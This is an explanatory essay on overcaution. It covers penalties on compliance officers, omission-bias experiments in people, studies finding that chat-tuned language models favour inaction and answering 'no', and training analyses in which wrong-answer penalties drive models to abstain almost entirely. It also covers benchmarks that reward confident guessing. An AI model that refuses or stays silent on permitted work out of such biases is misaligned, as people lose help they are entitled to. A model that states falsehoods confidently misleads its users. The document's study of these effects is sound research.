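Thomas Haider was chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, which transfers money between outlets worldwide, from 2003 to May 2008. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York listed his admissions in *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit* (2017). In April 2007 the company's fraud department recommended closing a number of Canadian outlets and gave him and other senior managers data on 49 of them. These 49 accounted for about 58% of all reported fraud in MoneyGram transfers to Canada over six months. Four outlets run by one man had drawn 150 fraud reports, with losses of more than $300,000.

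Haider had the authority to close the outlets, but the sales department objected and he left most of them open. By March 2007 he also had a draft policy for dealing with high-fraud outlets, but the company never adopted it because the sales department opposed it. The analysts who filed suspicious activity reports generally didn't see the fraud department's figures, because Haider had set up the programme that way.

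In December 2014 FinCEN fined Thomas Haider $1 million, and the government sued to collect the money and ban him from the industry. Haider argued that the Bank Secrecy Act requires "each financial institution" to run an anti-money-laundering programme, and that he was not a financial institution. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected this argument in *U.S. Department of the Treasury v. Thomas E. Haider* (2016), because a separate part of the act allows penalties against officers and employees who willfully violate almost any of its provisions. The government said he could have owed $4.75 million for the inadequate programme alone, at $25,000 a day for 190 days.

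That ruling only allowed the case to continue. Haider settled in May 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transfer companies. MoneyGram had agreed in 2012 to forfeit $100 million. According to the law firm Crowell's client alert, *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* (2017), Haider's penalty appeared to be the largest FinCEN had imposed on an individual.

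Haider resembles the officer with the 2% threshold, who gives in to the sales department. His punishment may still have made other officers more cautious. American Banker's *Fincen Hits Former MoneyGram Exec with $1M Fine* noted that the fine came while banks were "derisking", dropping whole categories of customers because of compliance costs and possible penalties. But banks were already derisking before the fine, and penalties on the banks themselves could explain it.

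### Eugene Mason and Bartholomew Battista

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, settled cases against two compliance officers in 2015. One of them, Eugene Mason, worked at SFX, which managed money for professional athletes. Its president allegedly stole at least $670,000 from three clients between 2006 and 2011, according to a case summary published by NYU. The SEC said Mason had failed to put in place policies that should have detected the theft. The firm's procedures called for reviews of client accounts, but he had not done these reviews for four years, according to the City Bar's summary. The SEC also held him responsible for misstatements in a regulatory filing. He agreed to pay $25,000.

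Bartholomew Battista was chief compliance officer at the asset manager BlackRock, where a portfolio manager ran a fund with large investments connected to his own family's business. According to BrokeAndBroker's *SEC Commissioner Gallagher Rages Against The Dying Light In Two Dissents*, the SEC found that Battista knew the manager had broken BlackRock's policy on private investments, and knew or should have known that nobody had told the funds' boards. Battista agreed to pay $60,000.

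In both cases, the SEC relied on a rule that requires investment advisers to adopt and implement written policies "reasonably designed" to prevent violations. The duty belongs to the firm, but the SEC held that each officer had caused the firm to breach it. Commissioner Daniel Gallagher dissented from both settlements and complained that the rule doesn't distinguish a compliance officer's role from management's.

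Battista's case is harder to judge. He had overseen a legal and compliance review that found no conflict of interest in the portfolio manager's position. The SEC disagreed. The City Bar objects that the SEC didn't explain why he, as well as the firm, should be liable, but accepts that his conduct could look egregious in hindsight.

### Theodore Urban

Theodore Urban was general counsel and head of compliance at the brokerage Ferris, Baker Watts. One of the firm's brokers, Stephen Glantz, defrauded clients between 2003 and 2005 and later pleaded guilty. The SEC's enforcement staff accused Urban of failing to reasonably supervise Glantz.

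The SEC's *In the Matter of Theodore W. Urban* (2010), an administrative law judge's decision, describes how little power Urban had. Glantz, a broker, worked for Louis Akers, the head of retail sales, whose department brought in 70–75% of the firm's revenue. The chief executive deferred to Akers, who once compared the compliance director to a member of the Third Reich in front of branch managers. In December 2004, days after learning that Glantz's clients knew little about the trades in their accounts, Urban recommended firing Glantz, who was about to finish the year as the firm's second most productive broker. Akers refused and promised to supervise Glantz closely, but did not do so.

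The enforcement staff argued that Urban should have taken his concerns to the board and, if the board did nothing, resigned and told the regulators. They asked for a $100,000 penalty for each failure and a ban from supervisory work.

Urban couldn't hire, fire or discipline Glantz. But an earlier SEC report had defined a supervisor as someone with enough "responsibility, ability or authority to affect the conduct" of the employee, and the judge reluctantly held that Urban met that test. She then cleared him because he had acted reasonably. Managers had repeatedly assured him that they were supervising Glantz, and an appeal to the board would have been futile. She called Urban the only person in management who had tried to deal with the problem.

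The enforcement staff appealed to the full Commission, but three of the five commissioners withdrew and the other two disagreed, as InvestmentNews' *Crucial SEC vote leaves compliance officers in the dark* (2012) reported. The tie meant the charges were dismissed, but it also left the judge's decision "of no effect", according to Prezioso, a former SEC general counsel. Compliance officers still didn't know when advising on a problem employee would make them that employee's supervisor. Urban had been cleared, but the judge found that he had already lost work and professional reputation because of the proceedings.

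The staff had also argued that Urban had to respond vigorously once he became involved. An officer who feared liability under that theory might stay out and leave a suspicious broker to the sales managers. That would protect the officer, but the firm would comply less.

### Officers punished for what they did not do

All four cases were mainly about inaction, which contradicts the claim that staff get into trouble mainly for what they approve. Haider didn't close outlets, Mason didn't review accounts, Battista didn't make sure boards received information, and Urban allegedly didn't push his warnings far enough. Regulators do sometimes punish compliance officers for something they did. The SEC fined David Osunkwo $30,000 and suspended him for a filing that overstated two firms' assets by nearly $120 million. He had relied on an estimate from their chief investment officer.

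The cases against these four officers are consistent with the broader claim that regulators punish misses more than false alarms. Each officer was accused of letting unlawful business continue, and none was charged for closing an honest outlet or reporting an innocent broker. Psychological experiments have examined whether people blame harmful acts more than harmful omissions, but a compliance officer is employed to prevent harm, so doing nothing offers little protection from blame. The officer's safest course is often to act, as it is with suspicious transaction reports.

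A written record is sometimes enough to protect a compliance officer. The City Bar describes two cases in which the SEC punished a firm but not its compliance officer. At Pennant Management, the officer had repeatedly asked for more resources, but the firm had instead cut $80,000 set aside for hiring compliance staff. At Pekin Singer, the firm had told the officer to spend only 10–20% of his time on compliance. These cases give officers good reason to put every warning and request in writing. That may help a regulator reconstruct what happened, but it can also lead to memos written mainly to protect their author.

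### How liability changes behaviour, according to the City Bar

The City Bar and the industry groups that wrote the report with it argue that the threat of liability can discourage compliance officers from doing useful work, isolate them from the rest of the business and drive some out of the profession. The groups include the main trade association for securities firms, whose members would benefit from milder enforcement.

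The evidence that personal liability deters people from compliance jobs comes mostly from surveys by the law firm DLA Piper. In these, 74% of chief compliance officers said they were at least somewhat concerned about personal liability, and in 2016 two thirds said they would think more carefully about future jobs because of it. *Compliance Officers* (Pacella, 2019) cites a press report that three times as many senior bank compliance executives left their jobs in 2015 as in 2014. But those executives may have left for other reasons, and officers who say that liability would affect their career choices may still accept a well-paid job.

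The City Bar also argues that hindsight makes these judgments unfair. An officer must decide quickly whether a procedure is "reasonably designed" to prevent violations, often with incomplete facts and under pressure from colleagues. Regulators usually consider the same question after a violation, when the weakness is easy to see.

Suppose 900 compliance officers run careful programmes with a 1% chance of a serious violation each year, and 100 run careless ones with a 10% chance. On average, nine violations a year will occur under careful officers and ten under careless ones. A regulator who took every violation as proof of carelessness would be wrong almost half the time, even if they were trying to be fair. Careful officers could reduce their risk of being wrongly blamed only by taking precautions that cost more than they are worth, or by leaving the profession.

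The City Bar wants regulators to publish formal guidance and, in general, to charge officers only if they acted willfully or recklessly, made no good-faith effort, or broke a clearly established rule. It also suggests anonymous summaries of cases in which regulators decided not to charge anyone. Officers now learn mostly from settlements, which are negotiated and often don't explain why one officer was liable and another was not.

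### Few cases, and the regulators' own criteria

Regulators say careful officers have little to fear. In 2015 the SEC's head of enforcement, Andrew Ceresney, said the agency charges compliance officers when they take part in misconduct, when they obstruct or mislead the agency, and when there is a "wholesale failure" to do their job. According to Pacella, he said the overwhelming majority of cases involved officers who had done one of the first two things or who also held another role at the firm, such as chief executive. The City Bar acknowledges that regulators had recently brought relatively few cases over conduct arguably in good faith.

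The third situation worries officers most. In 2018 the SEC upheld sanctions against Thaddeus North, compliance officer at a small brokerage, and said that officers could be liable if they failed "meaningfully" to implement a compliance programme. The City Bar considers this a lower standard than wholesale failure. But the case against North was clear. When he revised the firm's procedure for reviewing emails, he left in a template's instruction to enter a percentage or sample size. He received a 30-day suspension and a $10,000 fine. The SEC also said in its decision that regulators should not second-guess good-faith judgments made after reasonable inquiry and analysis.

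Officers may fear liability even when cases are rare, since a single charge can end a career. Cases may even be rare because officers are already very cautious. But if officers know that regulators mostly pursue people who ignored obvious warnings, a careful officer's risk is closer to the one-in-a-hundred example than the one-in-ten one, and pressure from the sales department may matter more.

### Compliance departments as window dressing

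Overcaution also requires an officer with enough power to stop business. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), argues that many compliance programmes mainly protect the company. American law reduces penalties for firms with "effective" programmes, but courts and regulators can't easily tell a working programme from an imitation. A firm that profits from violations can therefore adopt a code of conduct and training courses without changing how it does business. Honest firms need the same code and courses to avoid harsher treatment if something goes wrong.

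Krawiec found only three large studies of whether the programmes recommended in federal sentencing guidelines prevent violations, and none found that they do. The most recent found that firms with more of the recommended features had more willful and repeated workplace safety violations. The researchers suggested that some firms might be using the programmes to hide managers' involvement. Another possibility is that firms expand their programmes after getting into trouble. The study did not examine whether a firm had put a particular person in charge of compliance, so it provides little evidence about compliance officers.

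A firm can be overcautious even if its compliance program is partly for show. A weak compliance department may require training, signatures and reports from everyone, yet be unable to stop a star broker. At Urban's firm, the compliance staff noticed Glantz within months of his arrival, but the head of sales kept him on. Penalizing Urban for that would have given him a stronger reason to object, but no more power to get Glantz removed. Penalties on managers like Akers would address the problem more directly.

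### Current policy and the evidence on overcaution

In the United States, personal liability still depends largely on regulators' discretion, and FinCEN's 2025 reporting guidance didn't change that. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, makes a named manager responsible for compliance in advance. If a breach occurs in that manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for not having taken reasonable steps to prevent it. In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed simplifying the regime while keeping this principle.

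The City Bar's surveys measure compliance officers' worry and career plans. They don't show how many lawful transactions officers block, or how many they would block if they faced no personal liability. Some research cited by Krawiec comes closer to measuring overcompliance, because it compares professionals' warnings with the actual risk. One study found that personnel journals and journals for practising lawyers greatly exaggerated both the number of wrongful dismissal suits and how often employees won them, though the real cost to employers was slight.

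However, that study measured published advice rather than decisions, and fear of personal penalties isn't the only possible explanation for the exaggeration. Krawiec points out that greater legal risk makes compliance staff and lawyers more valuable. Advisers also know that a client who drops a lawful deal may never learn that the warning was unnecessary.

Building on the paper mill studies, researchers could test this more directly by comparing how often firms refuse customers before and after regulators charge a compliance officer at a similar firm. They would also need to check a sample of the refused customers, because refusals could increase if officers became better at spotting crime. To separate the effect of personal liability from that of the firm's own risk, they could compare how refusals change after regulators charge an officer and after they fine only the firm.

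## Blame for acting and for not acting, in people and language models

Regulators punished compliance officers mostly for things they had failed to do, but people often judge a harmful act more harshly than a failure to act that does the same harm. This tendency, called omission bias, is another possible reason for overcaution, because someone who has it may refuse a worthwhile transaction even if there is no penalty. Researchers have tested for it in people since the 1980s, and more recently in language models, with experiments that hold the outcomes fixed and change only whether someone acts.

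### The vaccine and the salad dressing

*Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) summarises experiments on imaginary vaccination decisions that Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron published in 1990. Subjects imagined a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. Ritov and Baron asked subjects how many vaccine deaths per 10,000 they would tolerate and still vaccinate their own child.

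A parent who only wanted the child to survive would accept any number below 10. Most subjects gave a number well below 9, and their average was about 5. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

These answers are action thresholds. If a parent counts each vaccine death as *w* times as bad as a flu death, and the vaccine kills *v* children per 10,000, the parent vaccinates when

*v* < 10/*w*.

A threshold of 5 means that *w* is 2. A threshold of zero means that flu deaths count for nothing compared with vaccine deaths. Parents with a threshold of 5 would refuse a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000. If the parents of a million children did so, 400 more children would die.

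How people group the deaths seems to affect the bias. It shrank sharply when the experimenters said that the children the vaccine would kill were the same ones the flu would have killed anyway. *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov, Baron and Sunstein, 2012), a reprint of the study, also reports that subjects became more reluctant when they heard that only children in a certain risk group could die from the vaccine, although the overall risk was the same and no test was available to identify those children.

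Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994), in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, studied real decisions by mailing surveys to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. According to Baron and Ritov, mothers who showed omission bias were more likely to resist the vaccine. However, readers of such a magazine are hardly typical parents, and mothers who already distrusted the vaccine may have answered more cautiously because of that distrust.

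The vaccine experiments asked people what they would do themselves, while *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) asked people to judge someone else. In its best-known story, John, a club tennis player, is about to play the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's salad dressing contains it. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in another Lendl orders it himself while John says nothing. In both endings John wants Lendl to fall ill, and Lendl does.

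In the first experiment, 57 students rated John's morality from 0 (not immoral) to −100. Spranca and colleagues wanted considered opinions, so they paid by the hour, put the endings side by side and asked for written reasons. Baron and Ritov report that in the tennis story, 10 of 33 subjects thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and none thought he behaved worse when he kept quiet. The other 23 saw no difference, so most subjects didn't show the bias in this case.

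In another of the 1991 experiments, a disease and its treatment could each cause brain damage. In some versions the treatment carried a 15% risk and the disease a 20% risk, and in others the risks were reversed. Subjects rated leaving the patient untreated more highly than giving a treatment with the same risk, whether that risk was 15% or 20%.

People may also prefer to keep things as they are. In a 1992 study, Ritov and Baron separated this preference from omission bias by describing situations in which keeping the status quo required action. Subjects then favoured letting things change, which suggests that they cared more about not acting than about avoiding change. A later study by another researcher and some of Baron and Ritov's 1994 experiments found both preferences.

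### A moral error, a sensible rule or self-protection

Spranca and colleagues regard omission bias as a useful rule that people apply too widely. Someone who fails to prevent harm often didn't know about it, while someone who causes harm usually meant to and made an effort. So blaming acts more makes sense when we can't tell what a person knew or wanted. That reason doesn't apply to the tennis story, because we know John's intention and it is the same in both endings.

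Some philosophers, including Jonathan Bennett and Peter Singer, argue that the distinction between acts and omissions has no moral importance in itself. Others defend it with cases in which acting seems plainly worse, such as one where a dictator threatens to shoot ten prisoners unless you shoot one. Spranca and colleagues reply that such cases usually include some other reason not to act. In this case, shooting the prisoner would show the dictator that brutal threats work, which is a reason to refuse even if acts and omissions are morally equal.

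Subjects often gave reasons about causation, and those who judged the harmful omission less severely tended to say that it hadn't caused the harm. In further experiments, people's judgments depended on whether the harm would have happened if the person they were judging had been absent. By that standard, a compliance officer who ignores a fraud looks fairly innocent, because the fraud would have continued without the officer. Regulators disagree because they hold the officer to a duty to intervene.

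Spranca and colleagues also suggest a self-serving motive, since people who hold themselves responsible only for the harm they cause don't have to worry about all the harm they could prevent.

Other people's opinions may matter more to officials and managers than their own. Suppose 10 in 10,000 children will die of flu without a vaccine and 5 will die from the vaccine if it is approved, and the public blames an official three times as much for each vaccine death as for each flu death. Approving the vaccine then brings 15 units of blame and withholding it brings 10. An official who values every child's life equally but wants to limit the blame will withhold the vaccine, and five more children will die. The public's omission bias gives the official an incentive to refuse, even though the official doesn't share that bias.

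The law can create the same incentive. Baron and Ritov note that American law held drug companies liable for harm from compulsory vaccines, even properly made ones, but not for harm caused by failing to produce vaccines. A company that understood this could reasonably decide not to make a vaccine.

Fear of regret is a more plausible explanation for the original vaccine results than fear of other people's blame, which is a poor explanation because subjects were making imaginary decisions about their own child on a questionnaire. In 1994 Baron and Ritov asked 62 students in Israel to compare two investors who had each earned 6,000 shekels and could have earned 10,000. One had switched shares and the other had decided not to. Forty-two students thought the investor who had not switched would feel better, and 19 thought the one who had switched would. When 6,000 was the better of the two possible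 results, more students thought the investor who had switched would feel better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Acting therefore seems to intensify regret over a bad result, and perhaps pleasure over a good one. That might encourage people to act if they got to enjoy the good results. The FDA reviewers got no credit for approving useful drugs, so they could expect little of that pleasure.

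Scientific American describes an online experiment in which 2,400 participants imagined a flu with a 10% chance of killing the patient and a vaccine with a 5% chance of doing so. Those playing a parent, a doctor or a medical director were all more likely to choose the vaccine than those deciding for themselves. If people were cautious mainly because others might blame them, they should have been more cautious when deciding for someone else, not less. But nobody could sue or dismiss these imaginary doctors, so the result is weak evidence of how real doctors behave when they can be punished.

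Real officials have sometimes said outright that they were protecting themselves. The FDA supervisor who feared that "we'll be toast" did so by delaying the approval of human insulin, while FinCEN complained that banks were protecting themselves by acting, filing reports to avoid scrutiny. People who protect themselves choose whatever is least likely to be punished, so they make the same choice as people with omission bias, who choose inaction, only when regulators punish acts.

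### Language models compared with people

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested whether language models have the same bias. Their first study gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative American sample and to four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), thirteen of the dilemmas set the consequences of an action against a moral rule, in situations such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, as in deciding whether to save water in a drought.

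In the 13 moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. Respect for rules alone therefore doesn't explain their preference.

The models also looked more altruistic than people, but only when altruism meant doing nothing. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or not. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

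The second study, with 474 people, found another bias. Most of the models tended to answer "no", so their advice could change with the wording of the question. Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate needs help. A model that answers "no" when asked whether you should leave the call to help is advising you to stay. If it also answers "no" when asked whether you should stay on the call instead of helping, it contradicts itself, because it is now advising you to act by leaving.

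The third study, with 491 people, used everyday problems adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The four models showed both biases again. According to 404 Media, rewording the questions changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models. People also showed much less omission bias than the models in these cases, which suggests that the vaccine and tennis results don't extend to every moral choice.

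People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of what they believe. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for this tendency in models and instead found that they leaned towards "no" in English, German and Polish, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. This makes it hard to explain the models' lean as copied from human survey answers.

### Three versions of Llama 3.1

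The fourth study examined where the biases came from. Chatbot developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then tune it to give answers that users and the company consider good. If the biases came from human writing, they should already be present after pretraining.

Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model: one that was only pretrained, one that Meta had tuned for use as a chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. According to Dolan, the chatbot version showed strong omission and "no" biases, and the other two did not.

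This is evidence against simple imitation, because the pretraining text comes largely from people, who often have omission bias, yet the pretrained model did not show it. One of the researchers, Maximilian Maier, told Dolan that efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour had "induced the biases". The paper is more cautious, saying that they "likely" arise from tuning models for chatbot use.

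The pretrained model's result is hard to interpret because it hasn't learned to answer questions reliably. If it had picked "yes" and "no" at random, it would have shown neither bias, however biased its training text was. A model's lack of bias is informative only if the model also responds sensibly to questions with obvious answers.

Centaur shows that tuning doesn't always produce these biases. But its developers trained it on people's choices in experiments, so we would expect it to answer much like a person, and people showed these biases only weakly in the same dilemmas. We can't tell from this comparison which part of chat tuning produced the biases.

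One possible explanation is that the people who rate a chatbot's answers mark down advice that could go wrong but overlook the harm from advice to do nothing. The model would then have learned to respond to an enforcement asymmetry like the firm's. Raters may also just like a cautious tone. Or developers may have trained the model to refuse so many dangerous requests that it habitually answers "no", even when "no" isn't the cautious answer. This explanation fits the "no" bias particularly well, because avoiding blame for rash advice would not by itself lead a model to reject inaction.

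Chat tuning changes all of these things at once, so the fourth study can't separate their effects. A cleaner test would train copies of one model that differ only in how much they lose for a bad answer, as experiments with explicit penalties for wrong answers do. Repeating the comparison on other model families would also help. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which instruction tuning strengthened certain other biases, so the effect may not be limited to Llama or to moral questions.

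### Inaction in both versions of a dilemma

When a model recommends doing nothing, the reason may be the outcome rather than a bias toward inaction. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) control for this by asking about each dilemma twice, the second time reversing what happens if nobody intervenes.

In one of their examples, you have badly injured a deer with your car, and you are with a friend who knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for your instruction, and the question is whether you will have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether you will stop them. "No" means doing nothing in both versions, but the deer goes on suffering in the first and dies quickly in the second.

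Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer "yes" and then "no", while someone who thinks it should live will answer "no" and then "yes". Answering "no" twice makes sense only if inaction matters more than what happens to the deer. Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias and two "yes" answers as action bias.

They wrote paired versions of 657 ambiguous dilemmas and had a language model answer each one as five kinds of moral philosopher. They kept the 218 dilemmas in which at least two of these simulated philosophers consistently chose opposite outcomes. Eight other models then answered both versions, without playing a role or explaining their reasoning.

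| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

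The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In all three model families with two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least of all, but it chose action in both versions of more than a fifth of the dilemmas, so it was biased toward action.

Some of the bias in the small models may be confusion. Gemma 3 12B answered "no" to about 77% of all the questions. A program that said "no" at random 77% of the time would choose inaction in both versions of 59% of the dilemmas and the same outcome in 35%. Gemma's figures of 55% and 44% aren't far from that, so it may often have failed to work out what its answer meant. Llama 3.1 70B said "no" about 53% of the time. Random answers at that rate would choose the same outcome in only half of the dilemmas, but Llama did so in 84%, which suggests it was mostly deciding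 what should happen to the deer.

The choice of dilemmas also raises the rates. The eight models showed omission bias in an average of 30% of the 218 selected dilemmas, but only 12% of those Lee and colleagues left out. The selected dilemmas were meant to be close, and a slight preference for inaction is enough to decide a close case.

Lee and colleagues tried four ways of reducing the bias by changing the instructions. The table gives averages for the eight models.

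| Instruction | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

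The two instructions that made the models reason before answering reduced omission bias. Those that asked for a tentative answer first increased it, perhaps because the models then found reasons to defend their initial "no". But only about half of the reduction from thinking step by step came from greater consistency, and the other half came from greater action bias. Stating a principle raised Llama 3.1 8B's omission bias from 49% to 90%.

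Lee and colleagues think the models improved because they considered moral principles before choosing. Their check of the step-by-step answers only partly supports this. Language about principles or duties appeared in 61% of the cases where a model moved from omission bias to a consistent choice, and in 45% of those where it stayed biased. But it also appeared in 62% of the cases where the model switched to acting both times.

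### Separating caution from the word "no"

In the deer example and the other dilemmas in the set, "no" always means inaction. A model that is merely biased toward answering "no" would therefore appear to have omission bias, and Cheung and colleagues had already found a bias toward "no". To separate the two biases, Lee and colleagues would have to add versions in which "yes" means doing nothing, for example by asking whether you will let your friend go ahead.

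In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave twenty moral dilemmas to ten leading Claude, GPT and Gemini models, in 1.35 million trials that varied the direction of the question, the order of the options and the answer labels. The largest apparent "yes" or "no" biases came almost entirely from the words and their position on the page. Several of the newest models seemed unbiased when Huang reversed the question, but a finer comparison revealed a bias towards one of the verdicts. Asking the models to reason changed these effects but did not remove them.

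Even the labels on the options can reverse a result. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) repeated an earlier test of whom a self-driving car should save when its brakes fail. An older, small Llama model appeared to have several moral preferences, including one for swerving rather than continuing ahead. Almost all of these preferences reversed when Oh and Demberg renamed the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

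Huang's results also suggest a way around the problem. When models stated their decisions in their own words and another model recorded them, the results agreed closely with a separate test that used a graded scale instead of yes-or-no answers. Researchers could ask about the injured deer this way, and any remaining preference for inaction would be much better evidence of omission bias.

### From dilemmas to legal decisions

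None of the models in these omission bias tests is among the strongest of late 2026. Lee and colleagues tested five more, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which chose inaction in both versions of 17.9% of the dilemmas, and Grok 4.3, which did so in 11.9%. GPT-4o did so in only 6.0% and chose action both times in 8.7%, so it had no overall lean towards inaction on this test, even though it was one of the four models in the 2025 study. If the bias keeps shrinking as models get larger, the strongest models should have little of it, but three pairs of models are too few to rely on.

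The dilemmas also differ from a bank's or a factory's decisions. Lee and colleagues chose cases in which moral theories disagree, so neither outcome is clearly right. The firm in the first example knows the probability of a violation, the gain and the fine, so it can calculate which choice is better. A model that leans towards inaction when there is no clearly right answer might still get that calculation right. Some defaults in the paired dilemmas also carry relevant information. If a friend is about to put down the deer, someone else has judged that it should die, which is a reason to hesitate before stopping them.

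Suspicious transaction reports would make a better test, because the cautious choice there is to act. Suppose a model has to decide which of a bank's customers to report. If it learned a general preference for inaction, it should report too few. If it learned to avoid whatever was punished in training, and missing a criminal was punished more than filing a needless report, it should report too many.

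## Training a language model with a penalty for wrong answers

Experiments with factual questions can isolate the effect of lopsided scoring, which the comparison of chat models could not do. Researchers change only how training scores wrong answers and refusals to answer, then count how often the model declines. They can also make the model answer the questions it declined and count how many it gets right, a check that nobody can run on the transactions a bank refuses.

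The usual training method is reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question and a grader scores each one. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that responses with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. Developers often add an anchor, a term that limits how far the model's probabilities drift from their starting values.

### Tests that reward guessing

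Most tests of language models encourage guessing, the opposite of the excessive caution that fines produce in firms. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason models state falsehoods so confidently. When they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

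"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale suggested that admitting ignorance could score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits what it doesn't know.

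This shows what the tests reward, but not how much of the guessing comes from them. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining alone would produce some false statements. Models also seem to have some of the information they need to decide when not to answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models and found internal signals that separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

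### Chow's rule

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for mistakes, as some school examinations do. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs *λ* and silence earns 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − *λ*(1 − *p*) on average, which is better than silence when

*p* > *λ*/(1 + *λ*).

This is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a recognition system should reject a case instead of classifying it.

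| Penalty (*λ*) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for answering when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.6 |
| 4.5 | 81.8% | −0.1 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the threshold *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) for a mistake, which is the same rule solved for *λ*. They want to add these thresholds to the main benchmarks because a separate test of honesty would have little influence while dozens of others reward guessing.

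Chow's rule is another form of the action threshold, because it sets the highest acceptable chance of being wrong at 1/(1 + *λ*). The firm in the first example stood to gain 100 and lose 10,000. If an unlawful transaction earned it nothing, its *λ* would be 100 and it would have to be about 99% sure before approving.

A model that follows the rule may still often stay silent. If *λ* reflects the real harm of a wrong answer, that silence is correct. Under its own scoring, a trained model is too cautious only if it stays silent on questions above the threshold.

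### How training can overshoot the rule

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, show that training can carry a model far past Chow's threshold, until it answers almost nothing. In their analysis the model computes a number *v* for each question and answers with probability *σ*(*v*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*v*). It answers half the time when *v* is 0 and about once in 1,100 when *v* is −7. Raising *v* slightly changes the average score on that question at the rate

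*σ*′(*v*)[(1 + *λ*)*q* − *λ*],

where *q* is the chance that the model's answer is right and *σ*′(*v*) equals *σ*(*v*)[1 − *σ*(*v*)]. The bracket is positive above Chow's threshold and negative below it, so each question pushes *v* in the correct direction. But the strength of the push depends on *σ*′(*v*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. A model that hardly ever answers hardly ever gets a score that could teach it to answer more.

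If every question had its own *v*, training would bring the model close to Chow's rule. In a real network, questions share parameters, so an update from one question also affects the others. Suppose 80% of the questions are hard and the model gets them right 25% of the time, while the other 20% are easy and it gets them right 95% of the time. With *λ* at 4.5, answering a hard question loses 3.125 points on average and answering an easy one gains 0.725. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which gains an average of 0.145 points per question overall. Answering everything loses an average of 2.355, so any change that makes the model answer all questions less often raises its score at first. The model stops answering the easy questions along with the hard ones, and by then the easy questions produce almost no training signal to reverse the change.

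The anchor is supposed to prevent such drift. It usually relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If *v*₀ is the original value of *v*, the divergence between the current and original chances of answering changes at the rate

d KL/d*v* = *σ*′(*v*)(*v* − *v*₀).

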